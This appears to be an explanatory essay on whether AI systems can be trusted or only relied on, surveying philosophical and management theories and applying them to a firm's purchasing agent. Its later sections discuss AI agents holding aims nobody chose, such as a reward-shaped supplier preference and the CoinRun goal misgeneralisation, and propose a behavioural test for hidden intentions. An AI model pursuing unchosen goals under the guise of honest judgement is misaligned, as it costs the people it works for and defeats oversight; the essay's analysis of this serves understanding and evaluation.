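# What trust in AI systems would require, and how it differs from trust between people

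## What trust between people rests on, and what changes with AI

Trust is an attitude people take towards those they let look after something that matters to them. It carries a risk, since a childminder may be careless or a bookkeeper may steal. Philosophers and management researchers have mostly studied trust between people. Most philosophers hold that it makes sense to speak of trusting anything else, such as a government or a robot, only to the extent that such trust shares important features with trust between people. This question now has practical importance because businesses can give software jobs that used to go to trusted employees.

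Suppose the owner of a small firm has for years relied on one employee to order and pay for supplies, and is now considering using an AI system instead. To know what she would be giving up, she needs to know why she trusted the employee.

### Reliance, and something more

To rely on something is to plan on it happening. The philosopher Richard Holton pointed out in 1994 that people can do this while having doubts about whether it will happen. In this sense, the owner relies on her van, the bank's payment system and her buyer. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires.

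Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people feel when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes the same point with an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray her. A firm's owner relies on the firm's van in the same way. But if the firm's buyer has been steering orders to his cousin at inflated prices, the owner has a grievance against him as well as a loss.

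People can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. Baier observed that shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves may keep using the shop. They no longer count on anyone's good will, but they count on the guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

The second part of Baier's account matters more for AI than the clock does. She argued that to trust someone is to let them take care of something one values, with some discretion in how they do it. Even a child sent to post a letter has some discretion, because the postbox may be sealed and the child must then do something sensible. A buyer has much more, since he decides whether a cheaper brand will do, whether a late supplier deserves another chance, and whether to stock up before a price rise. He would be of little use without that discretion, but it also lets him pass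 off a bad or self-serving choice as an honest judgement. So for Baier, the special danger in trusting is harm that the truster has not yet noticed, or disguised ill will.

People who mean well can still act in an untrustworthy way if they go beyond what they were entrusted with. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it, though nobody asked her to redecorate. A buyer who reorganises the firm's whole stockroom budget to be helpful makes the same mistake.

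### Three candidates for the missing ingredient

Baier proposed that trust depends on goodwill, meaning that the truster relies on the other person's caring about her or about what she cares about. This explains betrayal well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them, so goodwill may be unnecessary. It may also be insufficient, since Holton's confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. In her early work, Karen Jones tried to fix the theory by adding that the trusted person must be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her, but she later gave the theory up. Defining goodwill as friendly feeling excludes too many cases of trust, while widening it to cover every decent motive leaves the theory with little content.

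Russell Hardin based trustworthiness on self-interest rather than goodwill. In his view, a trustworthy person adopts the truster's interests as his own because he wants the relationship to continue. Hardin called these interests "encapsulated". The buyer looks after the firm's money because he wants to keep his job and his standing. This account fits much of commercial life. The usual objection is that it describes only reliability. The Stanford entry gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants them around to fantasise about. He has an interest in the relationship and serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

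On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motive for meeting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who habitually brings too much lunch and someone else who eats the leftovers. The person who eats them relies on the colleague but has no cause to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers. If the two have got used to eating together and have talked over the next day's menu, the colleague has something like a commitment and owes an apology if the food does not appear.

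Many readers will feel that a person's motive for keeping a commitment does matter. Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, illustrates this with a case in which John tells Charlie a secret, believing him to be a close friend. Charlie dislikes John and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. Charlie has met his commitment, but John would be hurt to learn why and would hesitate to confide in him again. A second example compares two characters from *Dracula*. Renfield serves the Count out of fear and a desire for immortality so strong that nothing could shake his obedience. Van Helsing stands by his friends out of real concern for them, but might fail them in some unlikely circumstance. If trustworthiness were only reliability, Renfield would be more trustworthy than Van Helsing.

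Kelsall still agrees with Hawley that trustworthiness in itself requires no particular motive. He argues that people trust one another *as* something, such as a friend, and that this relationship determines whether motives matter. John trusted Charlie as a friend, and friends are supposed to care. That seems right, and it means a firm requires less than a friendship does. An owner who trusts her buyer as an employee needs him to be honest about money and to stay within his job, but he hardly needs to be fond of her. She does need him to have no motive that works against the job. Some form of that requirement holds on every one of these theories, even Hawley's, because a buyer secretly working for his cousin would sooner or later break a commitment.

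### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Management research has a more practical breakdown. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. They then surveyed earlier lists of what makes people trust a particular person, some of them ten items long, and reduced these to three:

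- *Ability* is the set of skills that lets someone perform in a specific domain. A gifted analyst may be the wrong person to telephone an important client.
- *Benevolence* is the extent to which the truster believes that the other person wants to do her good, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without being obliged to or rewarded for it.
- *Integrity* is the truster's perception that the other person sticks to principles she finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at all costs has principles of a sort, but does not qualify unless the truster happens to accept them.

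A fourth factor, general propensity to trust, is a trait of the truster rather than the person being judged. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when the only evidence is a newcomer's reputation and past conduct, and benevolence to matter more as people get to know each other. They offered these as propositions to test, so the model is best read as an orderly checklist.

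Two details of Mayer and colleagues' account of trust bear on machines. Their definition covers only a party whom the truster *perceives* to act "with volition", that is, by its own will. They also denied that predictability amounts to trust. Knowing what someone will do helps only if the behavior is acceptable. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, nobody makes themselves vulnerable by bringing him any, because they can predict what he will do.

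### Why openness counts as evidence

People can judge ability from results, but they have to infer benevolence and integrity. One of the main signs they use is openness, which means letting others see one's reasons, one's interests and the relevant facts. The opposite worry is a hidden agenda, an undisclosed aim that shapes someone's conduct and that the person relying on them would object to. Baier came close to the everyday rule when she wrote that trusting is rational when there is no reason to suspect strong motives that conflict with what the truster is counting on. But having no reason for suspicion supports trust only if a bad motive would probably have been noticed.

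Between people it often would, and there are at least three reasons for that.

Lies are hard to keep consistent. An honest buyer who explains why he changed paper supplier only has to report what happened. A dishonest one has to invent a reason that fits the invoices, what he said in March, and whatever the old supplier may tell the owner at a trade fair. Each further question makes this harder, while an honest buyer can answer it with little extra effort.

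The dishonest buyer also stands to lose his job, his references and perhaps his liberty if he is exposed. David Hume, whom Baier follows here, thought a promise gets its force from the penalty of never being trusted again if you fail to keep it. So inviting inspection is a risk for anyone with something to hide, and most such people avoid it.

The third reason is that people resemble one another. The owner has been tempted, embarrassed and resentful herself, so she knows roughly how a bribe or a grudge affects a person and what it looks like when someone changes the subject. She can misread the buyer, but she has dealt with minds of the same kind all her life.

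How strongly openness suggests honesty depends on how much more often honest people are open than dishonest people are. Suppose 90% of honest buyers would hand over their correspondence with suppliers when asked, and 30% of dishonest buyers would. Handing it over then triples the odds that a buyer is honest. If dishonest buyers were just as likely to hand over a convincing file, doing so would not change the odds.

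A confidence trickster fakes openness by volunteering personal details, producing paperwork and urging the victim to ring the bank and check, on a number that he supplies. The three things that usually make openness good evidence fail against him. He needs to keep his story consistent for only a week or two, he plans to be gone before he is exposed, and he knows which signs people find reassuring. Openness is therefore much weaker evidence of honesty when the deceiver may be a specialist rather than an amateur with something to lose. Kelsall's Charlie shows a slower kind of failure. He does everything a real friend would do, perhaps for years. No record of his conduct would reveal his motive, because his secret aim has not yet led him to act differently from a friend, as it would if John lost his money.

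### Putting an AI agent in the buyer's place

The system the owner is considering is built on a *language model*, a program that takes in text and produces text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. The program gets its abilities from *training*, in which the developer (the organisation that makes the model) runs it on enormous numbers of examples and adjusts its internal numerical settings until the output comes closer to what the developer wants. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the deployer (the organisation that turns the model into a product or service) places before the user's text, often where the user can't see them. An *AI agent* combines a language model with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a means of payment, and works through a task in many steps, using the result of each to determine the next.

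The purchasing agent would watch stock levels, compare suppliers, place orders and pay for them. Orders average £500. A member of staff can check an order before the agent pays. Each check costs the firm £2 in working time, or 0.4 per cent of the average order.

Checking the human buyer's work could also damage the owner's relationship with him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a driver to go straight home, but then follows him all the way to make sure, and so seems to have stopped trusting him. Philosophers disagree about how much monitoring is compatible with trust, and some precautions, such as buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car, seem to do no harm. But an owner who went through every one of her buyer's orders would be showing him that she didn't fully trust him, and he might well resent it. If the agent is the kind of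 thing one can only rely on, not trust, there is no relationship to damage, and the only cost of the check is £2.

The change works against her in other ways. Like the buyer, the agent has discretion, so it could make choices that look like honest judgement but are not in her interest. She has lost much of her ability to tell when this happens. The agent has no job to lose and no references, and her experience with people may not help her judge a program that routinely produces fluent, friendly sentences.

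### The argument from missing intentions

A common line of reasoning takes all this and draws a fairly calm conclusion from it. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Interpersonal trust requires good motives in the one who is trusted.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. So an AI system can show neither benevolence nor honesty, and interpersonal trust in it is impossible.
4. So reliance on an AI system has to rest on evidence of how it performs.
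5. Any agenda behind the system belongs to those who develop or deploy it.

Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) briefly give the first three steps in *Trust in AI*, a review of 329 papers. They call it a "widely accepted assumption" that AI systems cannot have intentions, add that honesty and benevolence are necessary parts of interpersonal trust, and conclude that interpersonal trust in AI is "arguably" not possible. They do not separately defend the assumption in that passage.

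They nearly reach the last step. They write that decisions rest with the AI system while accountability rests with its developers, at least until someone works out what holding an AI system directly accountable would mean. But being accountable for an action is different from having an agenda, just as a dog's owner can be accountable for a bite without having wanted it. They also complicate the fourth step by noting that, among people, a run of correct answers is often not enough to earn trust, because observers want to know whether it came from a dependable mechanism or from luck. Evidence of performance will therefore have to include more than a count of orders that went well.

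The argument is appealing partly because its second step rules out bad intentions as well as good ones. If the system intends nothing, the owner can't rely on its goodwill towards the firm, but needn't fear that it will scheme to favour a cousin in the paper trade. This gain is smaller than it looks. Baier held that reasonable trust requires having no good grounds to expect ill will *or indifference*, and a thing without intentions is completely indifferent. Her example of the babysitter who ruins the nursery shows that harm doesn't require ill will.

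Whether the first step is true depends on the theory of trust. It is true on Baier's theory, because goodwill is a motive, and on Hardin's if an interest in continuing the relationship counts as a good motive. It is false on Hawley's, which does not involve motives, so a defender would have to argue instead that trust requires commitments and that software cannot make them. The definition used by Mayer and colleagues depends on whether the truster perceives a will in the other party, so an owner who wrongly believed that the purchasing agent meant well could satisfy it. If the second step is true, she would then be trusting something that cannot deserve that kind of trust.

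The second step is an ambiguous factual claim, because "intention" can mean a conscious purpose or behaviour organised around a goal. An agent that keeps trying suppliers until the toner is on its way has intentions in the second sense, at least to some degree, whether or not it has a conscious purpose. The final step also depends on what "intention" means. It follows from the previous four only if people deliberately chose every aim that shapes the system's behaviour, which still needs to be shown.

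If it can be shown, the owner's old question now applies to the vendor. Baier counted firms among the parties that people can trust. Jones restricted trust to things with wills, but she read "wills" broadly enough to include companies and government bodies. A vendor that secretly collected commission from the suppliers its purchasing agent favoured would have done what the crooked buyer did, and the owner could call it betrayal in the ordinary sense.

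## Deciding whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

The owner could accuse a dishonest vendor of betraying her, but philosophers disagree about whether she could ever say the same of the purchasing agent. Some think trusting software is a category mistake, and that she can only rely on it. Others think people trust ropes and calendars every day, and that most theories of trust are too narrow. In their survey of the dispute, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) call whatever turns reliance into trust the "extra factor". Most of the disagreement is about what that factor is and whether a machine could have it.

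### The case that trusting AI is a mistake

In a 2018 blog post for the United Nations University, *AI & Global Governance: No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson defined trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She argued that nobody can trust AI because it is a set of techniques for building systems, and its only possible peers are other software techniques, which don't trust anything.

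This argument is hasty. Trust doesn't require the two parties to be peers, since a small child trusts her father. And the owner is thinking of trusting one product with access to the firm's money, not a set of techniques.

Bryson's stronger argument is that nobody should *need* to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people can be held to account for what it does. Banks and governments are full of people who learn and act autonomously, and whose brains are harder to inspect than any software. Yet societies have held these institutions accountable for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why. Bryson wants software companies to log what code they write, when and why, to test it before release and to monitor it in use. They would be liable for damage unless they could prove they had done this. Her model was the driverless car, because after every fatality, she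 wrote, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did.

She fears that a malicious company could blame its product's autonomy or consciousness for damage that the company ought to pay for. An AI system with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company", because nobody knows how to build software that would respond to legal threats as a person does. Law deters people because they suffer when they lose liberty, property or status.

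Bryson also claims that people can know how likely an AI system is to perform its assigned task, "and only that task". This may be true of well-engineered software with a narrow job. But a purchasing agent that runs on a language model learned much of its behaviour from examples, so its owner can't find out why it picked one supplier over another from a log of who wrote which line of code. Durán and Pozzi raise a similar problem with placing all the trust in the engineers, who can't always foresee what an adaptive system will do. The claim that somebody should answer for the damage still stands, but the owner can know who is liable without knowing how often the agent will cause damage.

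The philosopher Mark Ryan reached the same conclusion by a longer route. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, was responding to the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines asked for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations around it. On his definition, A trusts B to do something when five conditions hold:

- A has confidence that B will do it.
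- A believes that B is competent to do it.
- A is vulnerable to what B does.
- B could betray A.
- A believes that B will act out of goodwill or a sense of obligation.

AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. In Ryan's view, it can't meet the other two conditions for trust, because it has no emotional states and nobody can hold it responsible for its actions.

On a less demanding theory, which Ryan calls the rational account, trusting someone only means predicting that they will do what you are counting on them to do, whatever their motive. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan says this is only reliance. An opponent could reply that he is assuming trust requires a motive, which is the point in dispute. Ryan's best support is Baier's point that trust can be betrayed, which a failed prediction alone can't explain.

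Ryan thinks that talk of trusting AI devalues trust between people, encourages users to see machines as human, and diverts responsibility from the companies that develop and use them. He limited his argument to narrow AI, or systems for specific tasks, and regarded anything more general as speculative. A language model that can both write a sonnet and order toner doesn't fit that label well. But the argument depends on feelings and responsibility, so a wider range of skills doesn't refute it. Ryan also doesn't conclude that people should distrust AI. He thinks people can rely on many things, or take them for granted, without trusting or distrusting them.

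### Trusting it as a source of information

Alvarado (2022), in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, argues that if people trust AI at all, they should give it only *epistemic* trust, which is trust in someone or something purely as a provider of information or knowledge. In his view, people design and use AI above all to extend what they can know, whereas a bulldozer extends their physical abilities. They therefore shouldn't model their trust in AI on their trust in a drug, or in a doctor who looks after them. He leaves open whether AI deserves even epistemic trust.

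The owner's van doesn't qualify for epistemic trust, though its fuel gauge might. The purchasing agent qualifies in part. When it reports that a supplier has forty boxes of paper at £3 each, it provides information that the owner can believe or check. If the price is wrong, she has been misinformed, but the account gives her no reason to call that a betrayal. She also depends on the agent to pay the supplier, which is an action rather than a piece of information. Alvarado's position suits a system that advises someone who then decides, but it covers less of what matters when the system spends the money itself.

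### Wider accounts of trust

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen says the usual theories have overlooked a form of trust in which a person stops questioning whether something will do its job. He trusts his climbing rope when he puts its reliability out of his mind, and his online calendar when he simply goes to whatever it lists. Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) explains that this attitude has two layers: a readiness to accept at once that the rope will hold, and a readiness to brush aside doubts about having accepted it. Nguyen thinks people trust in this way to extend their agency, by making other people and things part of how they act.

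By this standard, the owner trusts her van whenever she drives off without thinking about the brakes. She doesn't trust the purchasing agent while she still worries about each order, but she begins to trust it when she stops wondering about them. Failure can hurt someone who trusts in this way. Viehoff gives the example of a violinist whose bow fails during a concert, and who feels let down in a way that is more than disappointment but probably less than betrayal. The attitude Nguyen describes is real, and people can come to have it without deciding to, as the owner might after a month of orders that went well. But it is a state of mind, and she could have it about a bad product.

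Ferrario, Loi and Viganò define a plainer version of trust, which they call simple trust. A person has it when she is willing to rely on something for some purpose and plans to do so without gathering or processing more information about whether it is up to the job. Durán and Pozzi illustrate it with a doctor who tries out a system that recommends treatments, sees it do well for a while and then stops checking it. If she also believes that the system is trustworthy, she has the fullest kind of trust. Simple trust does not involve betrayal. Durán and Pozzi object that people often rely on things without monitoring them, so giving up monitoring can't be what turns reliance into trust. The van example supports this objection, since the owner may have stopped thinking about its brakes years ago and most people would still say that she relies on them. More oddly, an owner who relies on the purchasing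 agent and plans no checks because she is too busy would count as trusting it.

Nickel's account better explains how the purchasing agent differs from the van. He holds that trusting something means giving it discretion over a matter of value, while expecting both that it will serve its purpose and that it ought to. The van has no discretion because it goes where the owner steers it, whereas the purchasing agent decides whether a cheaper brand will do. Baier thought this kind of freedom made trusting dangerous. When a system fails, Nickel blames its designers. Viehoff replies that if the engineer betrayed you, it was the engineer you trusted, which seems right. Nickel's account still describes the owner's position well, since she gives discretion to a machine and expects people to answer for the results.

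Owens and Coliva more thoroughly reject the view that trust is reliance plus an extra factor. Owens objects that the standard theories never coherently define an attitude of trust. *Hinge trust* (Coliva, 2025) draws on Wittgenstein to describe a basic trust in people, objects and one's own senses that comes before any justified belief. The owner trusts her eyesight in this way when she reads an invoice, and she would hardly feel betrayed if she misread it. She might come to trust her van in the same way after long use, but not a new product whose costs and risks she is still working out.

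### Choosing the concept by what it is for

Viehoff suggests that the two sides should stop asking what "trust" really means and ask which concept of trust would be most useful. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" for its explanatory value and Pluto no longer counted as one. In his view, a concept of trust should separate trust from reliance, explain how trusting can be rational and support cooperation, make sense of the emotions people feel when trust fails, and account for distrust.

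Viehoff finds neither view of trust clearly better. On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, which loses the distinction between trust and reliance that Baier used them to draw. The narrow theories do little to explain the difference between using a gadget and building one's working life around it. Viehoff thinks either concept would do if everyone used the same one and knew what they meant by it.

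To reach this verdict, he has to weaken the idea of betrayal. When a student he trusted to attend an online office hour fails to turn up, he is slightly annoyed, but "betrayal" would be far too strong a word. So he proposes that the common feature of all broken trust is surprise, the sudden reversal of a reasonable expectation. This is hard to accept, because a burst tyre may surprise the owner as much as her buyer's inflated invoices do, yet she has a grievance only about the invoices. Baier's contrast was meant to capture that grievance.

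Viehoff is more persuasive about what happens when people don't share a concept of trust. Someone may apply "trust" to software in the wide sense but keep the feelings that belong with the narrow sense, so that she expects the program to care about her and blames it instead of the company when it fails. Ryan fears this confusion. Viehoff cites an experiment in which younger adults were more likely than older ones to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seemed autonomous.

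He doesn't think the danger settles the matter, because the narrow concept has a drawback too. If people can't trust software, they can't distrust it either, and they lose a way of warning one another. The loss looks small for the owner, who can warn her staff at least as well by saying "Don't let it place orders over £1,000" as by saying "I distrust it". If she suspects that the agent favours somebody else's interests, "unreliable" doesn't quite convey that, but she can make the accusation against the vendor. On balance, the narrow concept seems safer for a product like this one, so she can say that she relies on the agent and that she trusts or distrusts the people behind it.

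### A model of trust as a contract

The most useful account for someone in the owner's position comes from computer science. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) use "trust" when the user attributes intentions to the system and "reliance" when she doesn't. They hold that AI has no real intentions. The rest of their model can be used whichever word the owner prefers.

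Trust requires *vulnerability*. The user must be taking a risk, and she must see that an outcome is both bad for her and possible. A loan officer who uses an AI credit score takes a risk because the applicant may default. An owner who watches a vendor's demonstration with pretend money takes no risk, so her reaction isn't trust, although what she sees may be evidence about the product.

The purpose of trusting is *anticipation*, which means being able to plan on how the system will behave. Jacovi and colleagues use the word *contract* for a behaviour that the user counts on in a given context, an idea they borrow from Hawley and another philosopher, Jonathan Tallant. They insist on making the contract explicit. Their example is a program that is right half the time, which makes it no better than a coin toss until someone discovers a pattern in its mistakes. Suppose the purchasing agent always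 chose the right paper and the wrong toner, and the firm ordered each equally often. Only half its orders would be correct, but an owner who knew the pattern could still let it order the paper and order the toner herself. The contract "paper orders are correct" would hold even though "orders are correct" would not. The same system may need separate contracts for accuracy, privacy and fairness, each with its own evidence.

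A system is *trustworthy* to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. The user trusts the system to that contract if she believes it is capable and accepts the risk. She distrusts it if she believes it is incapable and so refuses the risk. Jacovi and colleagues welcome distrust when the system is in fact incapable, because it keeps the system from being used for work it can't do.

Trust is *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. One test is to imagine someone secretly making the system worse at its job. If the user's trust could change as a result, it was warranted. Accurate systems often have attractive interfaces, since a rich vendor can pay for both, but a user whose confidence came from the interface would stay confident if the accuracy collapsed. Her trust is unwarranted even if the system is excellent and never lets her down. Jacovi and colleagues cite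 an experiment in which even data scientists were prone to unwarranted trust.

Philosophers use "warranted" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes it to include justified, well-grounded and plausible. The stricter definition has the advantage of being testable. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring a user's trust before and after changing the system's real ability. During a trial, the owner could ask a colleague to put errors into some of the agent's proposals, on days he chooses, and see whether her confidence changed.

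The weak point in Jacovi and colleagues' model is that it defines a trustworthy AI system as one capable of keeping a contract. A buyer who secretly works for his cousin is capable of buying well for his employer but may not do so. The researchers recognise that trust between people depends on intent as well as capability, but they leave intent out for AI because they think automation has none. If training can give a system aims that nobody chose, the system might be able to keep a contract and still not keep it, so its owner would do better to ask whether it does keep the contract in the stated conditions.

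### Evidence from reasoning and evidence from behaviour

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two causes of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from reasoning that the user can observe, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. The user has to understand how the system actually reached its decision, and the reasoning has to match her idea of how such decisions should be made. A short decision tree, which is a fixed series of questions such as "Is stock below ten boxes?", would meet both conditions for the owner. An equally clear tree for diagnosing tumours would fail the second, because she doesn't know which questions it should contain. With a language model, she would also need to know that its written explanation describes what actually produced the decision.

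Seeing how an AI system reaches its results isn't always enough to justify believing them, even for experts. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from identity photographs. A researcher might show which facial traits led to each classification and still have no reason to believe any of the classifications.

*Extrinsic* trust comes from behaviour, as when a doctor has a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues say that for AI, this means trusting the evaluation. Evidence can come from an expert's opinion, records of actual use, or test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers. Records of use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases they include. Test sets can target a single contract but may not resemble the real work. Either kind of data misleads if the records are inaccurate, conditions have changed,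 or the measure doesn't match the contract. For example, a test that scored only price would pass an agent that bought the cheapest toner whether or not it fitted the printer. Jacovi and colleagues regard confidence based on knowing the developer's incentives as trust between people by proxy.

Durán has defended a similar approach, *computational reliabilism*, on which people can be justified in relying on a system whose workings they can't see, based on its technical performance, the scientific practice behind it and scrutiny by other experts. The definition requires useful results "more often than not". That standard is far too low for payments, since an agent that got 60% of its £500 orders right could ruin the firm. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge the problem of rare failures. A medical system might be reliable overall and still tell one patient with cancer that she is healthy. So the owner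 needs to know how much a failure would cost her and how often to expect one.

### What the dispute changes for the owner

If the owner can only rely on the agent, it owes her no apology when it fails. Her complaint goes to the vendor, as it would on Nickel's account too. The dispute also affects how companies sell these products. Ryan would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase, and Tallant, as Durán and Pozzi report, dismisses the promotion of trust in automated cars as marketing. People who hear a system called "reliable" can at least ask what it is reliable at. On Nguyen's account, the owner has a different reason to be careful, because she may stop asking questions before she has enough evidence to justify stopping.

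The firm loses the same £500 when an order goes wrong, whether she says she trusts the system or only relies on it. Durán and Pozzi found that everyone who defends trust in AI also accepts that the system must be reliable in some form. People who think AI can be trusted and people who think it can only be relied on would therefore have her look for much the same evidence, and she needs to write down what that evidence is meant to show.

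### The purchasing agent's contract

A workable first version might read:

- The agent reorders paper, toner, packaging and cleaning supplies on the firm's stock list when an item falls below its reorder level. It buys nothing else.
- It uses only suppliers that the firm has approved. Among offers that meet the specification and will arrive in time, it takes the lowest total price, including delivery.
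- No order exceeds £1,000, and the orders in any week total no more than £5,000.
- It pays only into the bank accounts that the firm has on file for its suppliers.
- It stops and asks a member of staff if a supplier's bank details change, if no offer qualifies, or if a price has risen by more than 10% since the last order.
- These terms apply to the version of the system that the firm has tried out, working from up-to-date stock records and under the firm's own instructions.

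An order that breaks any of these terms counts as a failure, even if the goods turn out to be useful. If the goods are worthless and the supplier refuses a refund, an average failure costs £500 and the worst costs £1,000. If every order in a week failed, the firm would lose £5,000, plus whatever it lost by running out of supplies.

The agent still has some discretion, mainly in judging whether an unfamiliar brand meets the specification. The owner can't write that judgement into a rule, but she can limit how much a bad one costs her. She should have the bank enforce both spending limits on a separate account that holds no other money, so that the most she can lose doesn't depend on the agent.

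## Checking the claim that AI systems have no intentions

Spending limits cap what the purchasing agent can cost the firm, but they don't tell the owner what it is aiming at when it chooses between two suppliers. According to the argument from missing intentions, it isn't aiming at anything, so she only has to worry about the people behind it. But "AI systems have no intentions" can mean at least three things:

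- AI systems have no conscious intentions, or none for which anyone could hold them morally responsible.
- AI systems have no goals of their own, meaning internal states that steer their behaviour towards some outcome.
- AI systems have no purposes except those that their makers gave them.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A dog that gets a biscuit for every lost shoe it brings home may start stealing shoes. Nobody would hold the dog morally responsible, but it has an aim that its owner didn't choose.

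If trust requires goodwill, AI systems' lack of conscious or responsible intentions is enough to rule out interpersonal trust in them. But that lack doesn't show that every agenda behind a system belongs to its developer or deployer. For that to be true, the system must have either no goals at all or only goals that its makers deliberately gave it.

Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, share Ryan's worry that treating machines like people lets developers avoid blame. But they also note that a system that learns from data may be more likely than other software to behave in ways nobody anticipated. Such a system might therefore have aims that no developer chose. Afroogh and colleagues call it widely accepted that AI has no intentions, yet they open the same review by warning of "manipulative minds". They presumably mean manipulation without conscious intent, which the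 owner also has reason to worry about.

### Predicting, planning and intending

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, as with a falling stone, or from its design, as with an alarm clock. One can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it would believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer has little choice but to do this, because she can't work out the next move from the circuits but can often predict it by assuming that the computer wants to protect its queen. For Dennett, if people can reliably predict a system's behaviour this way across many situations, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

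On this view, the owner can say the purchasing agent wants the toner to arrive if that helps her predict what it will do when a supplier runs out. She doesn't have to assume it feels anything. The usual objection is that this view is too permissive, since even a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. But people who know how a thermostat works gain nothing by talking about its wants, whereas nobody understands a language model's workings well enough to predict its choices from them.

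Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, also from 1987, treats intending as more than wanting, because an intention is part of a plan. If the owner intends to visit a supplier in Leeds on Thursday, she has to work out how to get there, she turns down a Thursday meeting in Bristol, and she doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go. Merely wanting to go wouldn't commit her to any of this.

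An AI agent can make a plan and act on it. When buying supplies for a firm, it may write "get three quotes, order by Wednesday" in its working notes, and that text then shapes its later steps. The agent looks for quotes, passes over a supplier that can't deliver in time, and tries another website if one fails. It is less clear whether the agent is committed to the plan as a person would be, since a new message may replace it. But if the plan lasts until the payment goes through, it still affects the firm.

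### A definition that can be tested

The owner needs something more practical to find out *which* aims an agent has. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other action just as good for the agent. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were sure to grow anyway. The definition excludes side effects, even ones the agent foresaw. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He wouldn't have lit the fire if the money had been coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still have lit it if something else had been about to destroy the car, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

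The formal version compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π′ another that it could have followed. EU is expected utility, or how well the agent can expect to do by its own goals and its own picture of the world. Y is a set of outcomes, and W is the set of circumstances in which they come about. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes in Y if, for some π′,

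EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W)

and no smaller Y or W would satisfy the inequality. "Fixed" means that in those circumstances the outcomes turn out as they would have under π, although the agent follows π′. Y can contain several outcomes because agents often act for several reasons, none of which would have been enough alone. The requirement that nothing smaller will do keeps out side effects and lucky accidents.

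Suppose the purchasing agent scores 10 points if the stockroom has paper by Friday and loses 1 point for the work of ordering. Ordering scores 9 and doing nothing scores 0, so it orders. If the paper were going to be there by Friday whatever the agent did, doing nothing would score 10, so it wouldn't order. The agent therefore intended to get paper into the stockroom. Its order also gave the supplier a sale. If that sale were guaranteed but the stockroom would otherwise stay empty, doing nothing would still score 0, and the agent would still order. It therefore didn't intend to enrich the supplier.

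A language model doesn't come with a list of its goals and how much each is worth, so Ward and colleagues add a definition of intention based on behaviour alone. To test for intention, an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this definition agrees with their goal-based one for an ideal agent, which always finds the best policy for its own goals, however circumstances change, and departs from the alternative policy only when it has something to gain.

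The owner could try this herself. Suppose the agent keeps buying paper from a firm called Northgate for £50 when another approved supplier charges £46. It may be trying to send business to Northgate, or it may have learned in training that completed orders count as success and prefer Northgate because its website rarely rejects them. The second explanation sounds more innocent, but either way the owner's firm pays £4 more per order. She could tell the agent that a standing order already guarantees Northgate its usual sales. If the agent then switches to the cheaper supplier, that suggests it was buying from Northgate partly to give it business. If it doesn't switch, she could guarantee that the cheaper supplier will accept the order and see whether it switches then.

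Ward and colleagues applied their definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One program trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It played well, but it had learned to go right, and when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still carried on to the end of the level. Another program trained with coins in many different places, and it changed course when the coin moved. On the original levels, an observer would have found it hard to tell which program had which goal.

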